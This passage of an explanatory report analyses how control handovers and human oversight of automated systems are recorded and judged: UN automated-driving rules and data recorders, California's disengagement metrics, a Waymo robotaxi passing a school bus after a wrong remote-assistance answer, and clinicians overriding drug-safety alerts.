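The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". When the system can predict that it will have to stop driving, for example at a motorway exit, it must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. When something unexpected comes up, such as roadworks or bad weather, the system must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. It must also issue one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt, leaves the seat for more than a second or seems unavailable. A driver counts as available only if at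 least two separate signs, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, have confirmed it in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car gives a warning, and it must request a takeover if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

The request begins with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and the car suspends any entertainment on its own screens. The system keeps driving meanwhile. Within four seconds, it must escalate the warning and, if the car is moving, add vibration if there was none. If the driver does not take over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The system then switches off, and the driver cannot reactivate it without restarting the car.

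Ten seconds is much longer than most drivers need to take over, but it is not meant for avoiding obstacles. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 278 metres in that time, while the regulation requires a sensor range of only 90 metres at that speed. The system therefore has to be able to stop for a blocked lane by itself.

### How the car recognises an override

A driver can switch the system off with a dedicated control, which must have some protection against accidental use, such as requiring a double press. The car must also make sure that the driver has control of the steering when the system switches off.

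Steering overrides the system if the driver's input passes a set threshold of force and duration. The threshold depends partly on whether the driver appears attentive, based on the direction of their eyes or head. Braking harder than the system overrides its control of speed, and pressing the accelerator may do so too. The pedals switch the system off only if the driver is also holding the steering wheel. Otherwise, a firm enough press, even by reflex, triggers a takeover request while the car continues to steer.

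During a takeover request, the driver can also take over by holding the wheel and looking attentive. The system may weaken or block a driver input that would cause an imminent collision. Once the system switches off, the car is not allowed to fall back automatically to a simpler function that keeps steering or controlling speed, because that could leave the driver unsure who is controlling what.

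### What the car has to record

The regulation requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from a British transport research company, compares such systems to an aircraft's black box. Under Regulation 157, the car must record these events:

| Event | Details stored |
|---|---|
| Activation | – |
| Deactivation | Whether the driver used the dedicated control, the steering, the accelerator or the brake (the pedals count only while the driver holds the wheel) |
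| Takeover request | Whether the reason was a planned event, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver, a driver who was absent or unbuckled, a system failure, or the driver's use of the brake, accelerator or indicator |
| Driver's input reduced or blocked | – |
| Emergency manoeuvre | Start and end |
| Minimum risk manoeuvre | Start |
| Severe failure | Whether it affected the lane-keeping system or the vehicle |
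| Collision detected | – |
| Trigger of the event data recorder, a separate device for crash data | – |
| Lane change | Start, end or abandonment |
| Crossing a lane marking to pass an obstacle | Start and end |

The car has to keep a record of when lane changes and crossings start and end only in certain cases, such as when they happen in the 30 seconds before a collision. An amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a website that tracks vehicle rules, clarifies that an "abandoned" lane change means the car had already begun to cross the line.

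Each entry includes the date and the time to the nearest second, with an accuracy of plus or minus one second. If two entries share a timestamp, the record must show which came first. The data must survive a crash and be protected against tampering. When the storage is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. A UN working group has considered requiring space for 2,500 timestamps to cover six months of use, or about 14 a day.

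### Working through a record

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway, and investigators later recover these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 08:14:02 | Activation |
| 08:31:40 | Takeover request: unplanned event |
| 08:31:50 | Minimum risk manoeuvre begins |
| 08:31:53 | Deactivation: steering override |
| 08:31:54 | Collision detected |

The system was in control from 08:14:02 until 08:31:53. The takeover request did not change that, because the system has to keep driving while it waits for a response. It was still in control from 08:31:50 to 08:31:53, while it was bringing the car to a stop. Control passed to the driver at 08:31:53, who was in control when the car crashed.

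The timestamps are too coarse to show how long the driver had. If both entries come from one clock that drops fractions of a second, the driver took over somewhere between a moment and almost two seconds before the collision. If each timestamp could independently be wrong by a second, the gap could be as long as three seconds. Either way, it was shorter than the four seconds drivers needed in the previous section's experiment. If the car had been braking at 4 m/s², it was still going at about 57 km/h when the driver took over. The finding that the driver was in control is correct, but it would be a poor basis for blaming the driver for the crash.

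The record also does not show whether the driver understood the situation. The same entry would appear whether the driver saw a lorry and steered away from it or woke up and grabbed the wheel in a panic. The car had to assess the driver's attentiveness to decide how much steering counted as an override, but the regulation does not require the car to store the result. The regulation does not require an entry for the escalated warning either, so the record cannot confirm that the car gave one. The record does show when the system detected the unplanned event, but the system may have detected it later than it should have.

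Some handovers are harder to classify. One permitted way to take over is to respond to a request by calmly holding the wheel and looking at the road, but the list of reasons for deactivation has no entry for this. If a driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car records a takeover request caused by braking and continues to steer while the driver controls the speed. The car does not record when the driver releases the pedal, so an assessor can tell when this shared control began but not when it ended.

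### What the 2026 UN rules change

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems in general. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other set is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States would have to bring into their own law. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country is expected to start that process itself and may conclude that it cannot adopt the rules.

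Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but a formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object. If more than a fifth of them object, the regulation fails. Otherwise, it takes effect around the end of January 2027.

The main change to recording is that a car must store continuous data as well as a list of events. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes time-stamped entries for activation, deactivation, leaving the conditions the system was designed for, and the system's response when it cannot continue. Around a trigger such as a collision, the car also continuously records its motion and data from its sensors. The drafters moved this guidance into annexes of the new rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD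 informal group status report to GRVA*. An April 2026 correction to the draft made images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

In the invented crash, images would help show what the car was about to hit. But if the collision triggered the recording, the images would begin at 08:31:47, seven seconds after the takeover request and too late to show what prompted the request.

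The data may be stored outside the car, but it has to be retrievable through a publicly available standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* adds that a car with manual controls must be able to show activation and deactivation data on its display. That could help a driver who disputes the manufacturer's account.

The new rules also put more weight on how systems perform after cars go on sale, which manufacturers must continuously monitor and report. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* describe this monitoring, together with the manufacturer's safety management and documented safety argument, as more central to the regulation than pass-or-fail tests. Monitoring could reveal a pattern of late takeover requests that no single crash record would show.

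*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European parts suppliers' association CLEPA, warns that requiring non-essential data would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle designs. The invented record suggests that some small additions would still be worth having. Storing whether the driver looked attentive at takeover would take very little space and show something that many seconds of motion data cannot.

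### California's annual count

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates the testing of self-driving cars in the state. A test car usually has a safety driver, an employee or contractor who watches the road and takes over when necessary. Under the old rules, companies reported every year how far their cars had driven themselves and how many "disengagements" there had been. Journalists and companies often turned these into a single score:

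$$\text{miles per disengagement} = \frac{\text{miles driven in autonomous mode}}{\text{number of disengagements}}.$$

A higher score looked better, but it depended heavily on the safety driver. Suppose a system drives 100,000 miles and gets into 20 situations in which it would crash without help. In another 200 situations it looks as though it might crash but would cope. Here is how the same system would score with three different safety drivers:

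| Safety driver | Needed takeovers | Needless takeovers | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert and relaxed | 20 of 20 | 20 of 200 | 2,500 |
| Alert and cautious | 20 of 20 | 180 of 200 | 500 |
| Inattentive | 15 of 20 | 0 of 200 | 6,667 |

The system scores five times worse with the cautious driver than with the relaxed one. It scores best with the inattentive driver, who fails to prevent five crashes. Improving the system may barely improve the score. If engineers halved the number of dangerous situations, the cautious driver would still take over 190 times, for a score of 526.

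Routes also distort the score. Suppose a system needs help once every 500 miles in a city and once every 10,000 miles on a motorway. The same system would score about 3,450 if 90% of its test miles were on motorways, but about 550 if 90% were in cities. Companies with small fleets also have very uncertain scores. Two disengagements in 20,000 miles give a score of 10,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2,800 to 83,000.

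Companies also had to decide which deactivations to count. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the rule's own definition covered only deactivations after a failure of the technology or when safe operation required the driver to take over. Two companies could reasonably disagree about when safety had required a takeover.

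### The replacement

On 28 April 2026, California adopted new rules that dropped the disengagement reports. The DMV said it dropped them because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the new data companies must report, including system failures, hard braking, vehicles that become immobilised and miles travelled. Some provisions took effect immediately, and the state is phasing in others.

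The closest replacement for a disengagement is the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching for hazards. California DMV's *Express Terms* define the failure as a malfunction, in the automated system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of that task "on a sustained basis". Companies report a failure only when a test driver takes over in response to it. The DMV says commenters asked for this measure to avoid burdensome reporting of routine deactivations.

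The DMV was right that the old scores could not be used to rank companies. Publishing them may have been dangerous, because a company could improve its score by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, and some drivers would then wait too long.

But counts that rank companies poorly can still be useful. If a company keeps the same drivers and routes, and its disengagements rise from 200 to 300 after a software update, something has probably gone wrong. Public counts let outsiders notice the rise and ask why. They were also among the few figures outsiders had, since companies refuse to publish how often their cars need remote help. The state could have kept the raw counts and required companies to report the road type and reason for each takeover.

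The new measure avoids penalising cautious drivers, but it relies on companies to decide what counts as a malfunction. Suppose that, of the 20 needed takeovers in the example, 4 followed a broken sensor or a computer fault. In the other 16, the equipment worked but the software misjudged something, such as where a cyclist was going. A company could argue that these 16 were brief errors by a working system and report only 4 failures, or one per 25,000 miles. Another company could report all 20, or one per 5,000 miles, because the definition includes cases in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited". Both readings are plausible, and the resulting rates differ by as much as the scores of the relaxed and cautious drivers.

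The measure has other gaps. A driver takeover is not necessarily a failure if the car has left the conditions it was designed for, such as by driving into heavy rain. A failure that the driver does not notice is not reportable under this measure either, although it may appear in the data as hard braking or a collision.

This leaves too much to the company's judgment, particularly for software errors, which outsiders most need to know about. The DMV can ask a company for more information about an incident only if it knows the incident happened. Clear guidance on whether a misjudgment counts as a malfunction would help, as would a list of the takeovers each company decided not to report.

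Time-stamped records like those in the UN rules could make the sorting less subjective. They would separate takeovers that the car requested from those that the driver started, without anyone having to judge whether the system had malfunctioned. The driver-started takeovers would still include both responses to software errors and needless takeovers by cautious drivers, so someone would have to review the footage to tell them apart.

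## A robotaxi that asked a person and got the wrong answer

A robotaxi has no driver to take over when it meets something it cannot interpret, but it can send a question to a person in an office, possibly a thousand miles away. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a car run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, sent a remote worker a question about a school bus. The worker answered incorrectly, and the car then drove past the bus illegally.

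### The session

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them. Its preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives this sequence:

1. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.
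2. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped for the bus, the first vehicle to do so.
3. While the Waymo stood there, three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, in the lane next to the Waymo.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody crashed.

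No control handover occurred in this session, because the agent only supplied a fact and the car did all the driving. An assessor can still judge the request. It was sound because it concerned the right thing and the car sent it while stationary, when waiting did almost no harm. The wording was weaker because it combined two questions, so "No" could mean that this was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

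The car broke a boundary. Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped for a bus showing these signals, even if other vehicles pass it, as five did here. The violation is unusually well established because the rule is written down and the bus had its own cameras. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports of Waymos passing buses come from Austin because its buses have these cameras. In a city without them, the same mistake might appear only in the company's log.

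The account gives no times for the question or the answer, so the delay is unknown. A faster wrong answer would only have sent the car past the bus sooner. The intervention that mattered was stopping the car from moving off after the wrong answer. Nobody did this, and Waymo's agents do not keep watching a car after answering its question. An assessor should therefore record a missed intervention, which has no delay to measure.

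That leaves the human answer, which was wrong and took full effect. The order of events suggests that the answer led the car to proceed, but the board has not yet determined the probable cause. Proving the connection would require the car's own estimates, from before and after the answer, of whether the signals were active.

### Advice and remote driving

In remote assistance, a person gives a driverless car information or advice, and the car decides what to do with it. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates over a live connection. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies and asked, among other things, which of these their staff do. His office analysed the replies in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

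Six of the seven described only assistance. Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's car stops and proposes a plan, which the agent can approve or replace.

Waymo's letter describes tasks ranging from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Software assigns each request to an available agent with the right certification, who answers it and returns to the pool. Waymo also has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, but had used it only in training as of February.

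Tesla is the exception because its staff can drive a car remotely as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph.

The distinction matters for safety because a car that does its own driving can still brake for a pedestrian when the connection fails. It is less useful for identifying who made a decision. The agent in Michigan could not steer or brake, but their one-word answer probably determined whether the car moved.

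### Do the cars ignore bad advice?

According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, every company gave assurances that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, and the Austin session casts doubt on those assurances. "Every" is slightly too strong, because Tesla describes limits on speed, acceleration and connection quality in its letter but never says that its cars reject bad advice.

The other six promise different things. Zoox says its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Motional gives the example of an object in the planned path. Waymo says its system can reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths, and it says it tests for this in every software release cycle. It describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

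These examples are about avoiding collisions. A check for obstacles would not have stopped the Waymo in Austin unless someone was in the road. The advice was dangerous because it was false, and a false statement is much harder for a car to reject than a path that leads into a cyclist. To reject the "No", the car needed good evidence that the signals were active, and if it had that evidence, it might not have needed to ask.

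One session is enough to disprove the broad claim that the cars ignore bad advice, but this one did not test the narrower claim that they won't follow advice into a collision. Testing either claim properly would mean collecting many wrong answers and counting how many the car rejected, as well as how many correct answers it rejected. Waymo logs every interaction and audits samples of them, so it should be able to estimate both rates, but it has published neither.

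### When a cautious car relies on a fallible person

A simple formula shows how the errors combine. Consider only buses with active signals, and let

$$E = (1-a)\,e + a\,h\,(1-r),$$

where $E$ is the share of these buses that the car wrongly passes, $a$ is the share it asks about, $e$ is its error rate when it decides alone, $h$ is the share of human answers that are wrong, and $r$ is the share of wrong answers that the car rejects.

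No company has published these numbers, so suppose the car asks about 20% of buses, gets a wrong answer to 2% of its questions, and makes an error on 0.1% of the buses it decides alone. Suppose also that it would be wrong 10% of the time if it had to guess in the cases it now asks about.

| What the car does when unsure | Buses wrongly passed, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Guesses | 208 |
| Asks, and accepts every answer | 48 |
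| Asks, and rejects half of the wrong answers | 28 |
| Stays stopped until the bus leaves | 8 |

Asking a person cuts errors by more than three-quarters compared with guessing. When the car accepts every answer, 40 of the 48 remaining errors come from people, so a company could make its software much better at the easy cases and barely change the total.

Staying stopped is safest, but the car could block the road for hours if the bus is parked and empty. As a compromise, the car could pass only if a second person agreed. If the two people's mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only 0.04% of the time, but their mistakes probably would not be independent because both would be looking at the same picture. If half of the wrong answers came from pictures that would mislead anyone, a second opinion would remove only about half of the errors.

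The formula also shows why ordinary test results could be too optimistic. Cars send agents the confusing cases, so $h$ has to be measured on those cases. An agent who is right 99.9% of the time about clearly visible buses may do much worse on a bus half hidden by glare.

### Network delay and human delay

Markey's letter asked how long it takes from a car's request until a person begins to deal with it. Most of the companies that gave a figure instead gave network latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the office. The Senate report lists these one-way figures:

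| Company | Typical latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | – | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Tesla | – | – |
| Waymo | 150 ms for US offices, 250 ms for those abroad | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |

The full delay has four parts:

$$T = t_{\text{to office}} + t_{\text{queue}} + t_{\text{look and answer}} + t_{\text{to car}}.$$

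Only Waymo's letter describes the total time, which it puts at "a matter of seconds" on average. If that means five seconds, the network accounts for 0.3 seconds with a US agent and 0.5 seconds with one abroad, so moving every agent to the US would save 0.2 seconds.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines partly because of this extra latency, and asks whether old information misled the agent in the Austin session. That agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines. Latency on the scale in the table is a poor explanation for the mistake, because the bus's arms were out both when the Waymo stopped and when it drove off, so a picture a quarter of a second old would have shown the same thing. A frozen or badly blurred picture could explain the mistake, and so could the agent hurrying.

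Latency matters much more for remote driving. The Senate report cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 ms. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that allows remote driving at that speed, gave no latency figure.

### Seventy people and three thousand cars

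Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of remote agents on duty at about 70 at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is 43 cars per agent. Researchers who study people supervising several robots assess such ratios with two quantities. Neglect time ($NT$) is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time ($IT$) is how long a person spends on it when it needs help. The number of robots one person can handle is called the fan-out:

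$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT}.$$

Assuming each answer takes an agent 30 seconds, a fan-out of 43 cars per agent requires each car to go about 21 minutes between answers. The true requirement is looser because the whole fleet is never on the road at once.

Fan-out assumes that cars take turns requesting help. When requests arrive at random, some have to wait, and queueing theory can be used to estimate how long. Suppose agents are busy 90% of the time. If each agent serves a separate group of cars, the average wait under the standard model is four and a half minutes. If all 70 agents share one queue, it is just over a second, because an agent is nearly always about to become free. Waymo's pool works roughly like the shared queue, although under the certification rules not every agent can take every request.

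A shared queue is of little use when many cars need help at once. If a power cut knocked out a city's traffic lights and 700 cars sent requests at the same time, 70 agents would need five minutes to answer them all. An assessor therefore needs the longest waits as well as the average. It also helps to check whether agents make more mistakes as the queue grows. Waymo scores its agents on both correctness and handling time, and improving one can worsen the other.

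The number of agents on staff doesn't show how much the cars depend on people. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents could give at most 8,400 answers an hour. The fleet drives about 24,000 miles an hour in total, so the cars could be using an answer as often as every 2.8 miles. But the cars could also be using one every thousand miles, with the agents mostly idle.

### The figures the companies withheld

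Markey asked how often cars request help and how often the human's input changes what the car does. All seven companies declined to say. In its letter, Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also said the raw number of requests is "not material" to judging its system, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers.

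May Mobility argued that its rate is always changing and that, without a standard way of counting, the numbers could mislead. Nuro cited security, privacy and commercial secrecy, and Aurora offered a private briefing. Tesla didn't answer the question and made a general claim of trade secrecy, while Motional and Zoox gave no specific reason. Motional said that unusual static obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but this is a share of the total, so it could fall even if the cars were asking for help more often.

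The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey replies that companies making bold safety claims owe the public an account of how much their cars rely on people. May Mobility has a point about comparisons, because request counts, like California's old disengagement counts, would make a cautious car that asks often look worse than a reckless one that never asks. But that is a reason to agree on definitions. Waymo's argument supports publishing the second figure Markey asked for, which would exclude requests the car resolved on its own.

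Neither figure would show how often the answers are wrong, which is the question the Austin session raises. A company could estimate this with a small audit. If it checked 1,000 randomly chosen answers and found 20 wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate would run from 1.3% to 3.1%. Publishing that estimate would probably give competitors little advantage.

Markey also asked for details of any crash, near miss or disengagement that remote assistance had contributed to. On 17 February, five weeks after the Austin session, Waymo declined to answer, again citing confidentiality. The safety board published its account two weeks later.

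### The school bus recalls

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before the January session, at least some of them for a different reason. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed in December, a software release from August 2025 had changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. A car that had stopped for a bus could then drive on because its software classified it as blocking the bus. Waymo had installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. The report does not mention wrong answers from remote agents.

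A camera on the bus would record a Waymo stopping and then leaving too early, whether the mistake came from the prediction software or from a remote agent who misread a picture. An investigator needs the remote assistance log to tell which happened. The two errors call for different remedies, because correcting the software would not keep an agent from misreading a picture.

A stricter limit on when the car could drive would have prevented both kinds of error. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children were getting on and off buses, which would have kept the car off East Oltorf Street at 7:55 on a school morning. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. According to Koopman, Waymo refused the district's request.

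In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Opening the query does not mean NHTSA found that the fix failed. At least one later incident, the January session, involved a wrong human answer, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential.

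Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because schools close for the summer and a citation usually depends on somebody recording the car.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that further recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. If Waymo still had only 70 agents on duty for this larger fleet, there would be about 64 cars per agent.

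The safety board's account of the Austin session was still preliminary in September 2026. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 at the earliest.

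## Clinicians accepting or overriding computer advice

In medicine, software usually advises and a clinician decides, whereas in Austin a person advised a computer, which then acted. Control of the patient's care never passes to the software, so there is no handover to check. Judging the session mostly means judging whether the clinician was right to accept or override the advice. Researchers have done this with drug-safety alerts since about 2000, and more recently with AI systems that suggest a diagnosis.

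### Grading an override from the patient's chart

When a doctor enters a prescription, software can check it against the patient's allergies, kidney function and other drugs. If the software finds a possible danger, it displays an alert, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the alert and prescribes anyway. The override rate is the share of alerts that doctors override. Override appropriateness is the share of those overrides that reviewers later judge clinically justified.

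*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts. The override rate in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that reviewers called inappropriate varied far more, from 3.2% to over 90%.

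*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Over three years, the practices' software issued 24,849 drug interaction alerts, and prescribers overrode 60.2% of them. The hospital group had already shortened its list of interactions to reduce false positives, and the overridden alerts warned of combinations likely to cause serious injury. Prescribers had to select a reason from a menu, such as "Will monitor as recommended", to override an alert.

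The researchers took the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and drew eight overrides at random from each, 496 in all. They graded them in two stages:

1. A panel of physicians and pharmacists screened the drug combinations against reference databases. It marked an override as inappropriate if, for example, the two drugs together raised the risk of seizures, heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The other 338 overrides (68.2%) counted as appropriate.
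2. A pharmacist read the charts for those 338, from the date of the alert onwards, to see whether the prescriber had done what the chosen reason implied. A promise to monitor counted as kept only if someone ordered the right test in time, which meant within three days for methotrexate and two weeks for digoxin. A claim that the patient already tolerated the combination counted only if five half-lives of the newer drug had passed, roughly the time a drug takes to reach a steady level in the body.

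Prescribers had followed through in 214 of the 338 cases. They did worst on monitoring, where they kept 43 of 121 promises (35.5%).

On paper, 68.2% of the overrides were acceptable, but only 43.1% (214 of 496) were both acceptable and followed through. The lower figure is better for judging a session, because "will monitor" justifies the risk only if somebody monitors. It may be a little too low, since some patients could have had tests outside the hospital group that never reached their charts. Neither figure describes a typical prescriber, because the sample included only the heaviest overriders.

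### Three wards with the same override rate

It is tempting to read a 90% override rate as evidence of careless doctors, or else of useless alerts. Here are three invented wards that each receive 100 alerts and override 90 of them:

| | Ward A | Ward B | Ward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that mattered | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Important alerts accepted | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Important alerts overridden | 0 | 40 | 9 |
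| Unimportant alerts accepted | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Unimportant alerts overridden | 90 | 50 | 81 |
| Override appropriateness | 100% | 56% | 90% |

Ward A has excellent doctors but poor alerts. Ward B has much better alerts, but its doctors ignore four out of five important ones. In Ward C, the doctors accept one alert in ten at random, without reading them. Reviewers would still find 90% of Ward C's overrides appropriate, because 90% of its alerts were unimportant.

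Ward C is a problem for most of this literature, which grades only the alerts that clinicians override. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* is an exception. Its reviewers examined 200 overridden alerts and 182 that physicians had not overridden, and found only 28 of the 382 (7.3%) clinically relevant. Even if all 28 were among the alerts not overridden, the other 154 in that group were irrelevant. The study covered only the 20 drugs whose alerts physicians overrode most, so the hospital's other alerts may well be better. But an assessor who looked only at overrides would have missed the needless acceptances.

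Averages across alert types also hide large differences between them. In Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, hospital staff overrode 73.3% of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate across all the alert types studied. They judged 98% of duplicate-drug overrides appropriate, which suggests that the hospital could drop most of those alerts. When the alert proposed a different drug because of the patient's kidney function, they judged only 2.2% appropriate, so the doctors' behaviour in those cases needs explaining.

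Reviewers' grades of overrides do seem to be related to patient harm. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies, including one from intensive care that looked for harm after overrides. Definite or potential harm from the drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. About five in six inappropriate overrides therefore led to no detected harm, so a reviewer who judged them by results would have cleared most of them. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues included assessed clinical outcomes.

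### Reviewers who agree, and studies that don't

Studies of overrides usually report how well their reviewers agreed, using kappa, a score on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. In Poly and colleagues' review, kappa ran from 0.79 to 0.97, which is excellent. The results for similar alerts look much less reassuring when set next to each other:

| Alerts and setting | Period | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Kappa |
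|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions, outpatients (Slight and colleagues) | 2009–2011 | 60.2% | 68.2% | 0.84 |
| Drug interactions, outpatients (another study) | 2009–2011 | 60.2% | 12% | 0.89 |
| Kidney function, outpatients | 2009–2011 | 78.2% | 29.4% | 0.93 |
| Kidney function, intensive care | 2009–2011 | 74.4% | 27% | 0.79 |
| Kidney function, intensive care | 2016–2017 | 97.1% | 87.5% | 0.89 |

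The studies in the top two rows share several authors, the three-year period and the override rate, so they probably drew on the same pool of alerts. Yet one found most overrides appropriate and the other found hardly any. Sampling could explain part of the gap, although the heaviest overriders came out better, when one would expect them to come out worse. The criteria are a more likely cause. Each research team writes its own rules for what counts as appropriate and revises them until its members are satisfied. Kappa measures whether two people apply those rules in the same way, but not whether the rules are right.

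The last two rows suggest that override rates can rise without care getting worse. Doctors overrode kidney alerts more often in the later study, and a far larger share of those overrides were appropriate. The software may have begun to produce more trivial alerts, which doctors were right to dismiss.

Hindsight bias is harder to measure. A reviewer who reads a chart from the date of the alert onwards also learns what happened next, and an override looks reckless if the patient then collapsed. The bias can also favour the prescriber. In Slight and colleagues' sample, prescribers chose "other" 80 times without typing an explanation, and the reviewer found a possible reason in the chart for 70 of them. Some of those were surely the real reasons. But Slight and colleagues suspect that some prescribers clicked whatever would close the window, and the reviewer may have supplied explanations for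 them.

Reviewers' knowledge of the prescriber can also influence their grades. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, the source of the outpatient kidney figures, the reviewers knew that they might be assessing physicians who often overrode alerts, but not how often any individual had done so.

An assessor can reduce both problems by first hiding the prescriber's response and everything in the chart after the alert from the reviewer. The reviewer writes down what should be done, then sees the hidden material and checks the follow-through. This takes longer, and the reviewer still depends on what staff recorded in the chart.

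### Answer, advice, second answer

Alerts are convenient to study because they appear after the doctor has entered an order. The log therefore holds the doctor's original order, the computer's advice and the doctor's decision after seeing it. For other kinds of advice, researchers create this sequence by having participants answer, see the AI's recommendation and answer again.

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this design, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the person started out wrong and the advice was right, and gives the share in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases in which the person started out right and the advice was wrong, and gives the share in which the person held firm:

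$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{first wrong, advice right, final right}}{\text{first wrong, advice right}}, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\text{first right, advice wrong, final right}}{\text{first right, advice wrong}}.$$

Ideally both equal 1. Suppose a doctor works through 100 cases like this:

| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | 58 | 0 |
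| Right | Wrong | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | | 100 | 78 | 22 |

Relative AI reliance is 11/22, or 50%, and relative self-reliance is 9/12, or 75%. The doctor gained 11 correct answers from good advice and lost 3 to bad advice, which raised the score from 70 to 78. The AI alone scored 80, so the doctor would have done slightly better by copying it. The doctor could have reached 92 by accepting all of the AI's correct advice and none of its incorrect advice.

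Like hits and false alarms, the two measures need to be read together, because someone who always copies the AI has an RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%. More generally, someone who switches in a fixed share of disagreements without considering the case will have an RAIR and RSR that total about 100%. This doctor's total 125%, which is evidence of some ability to tell good advice from bad.

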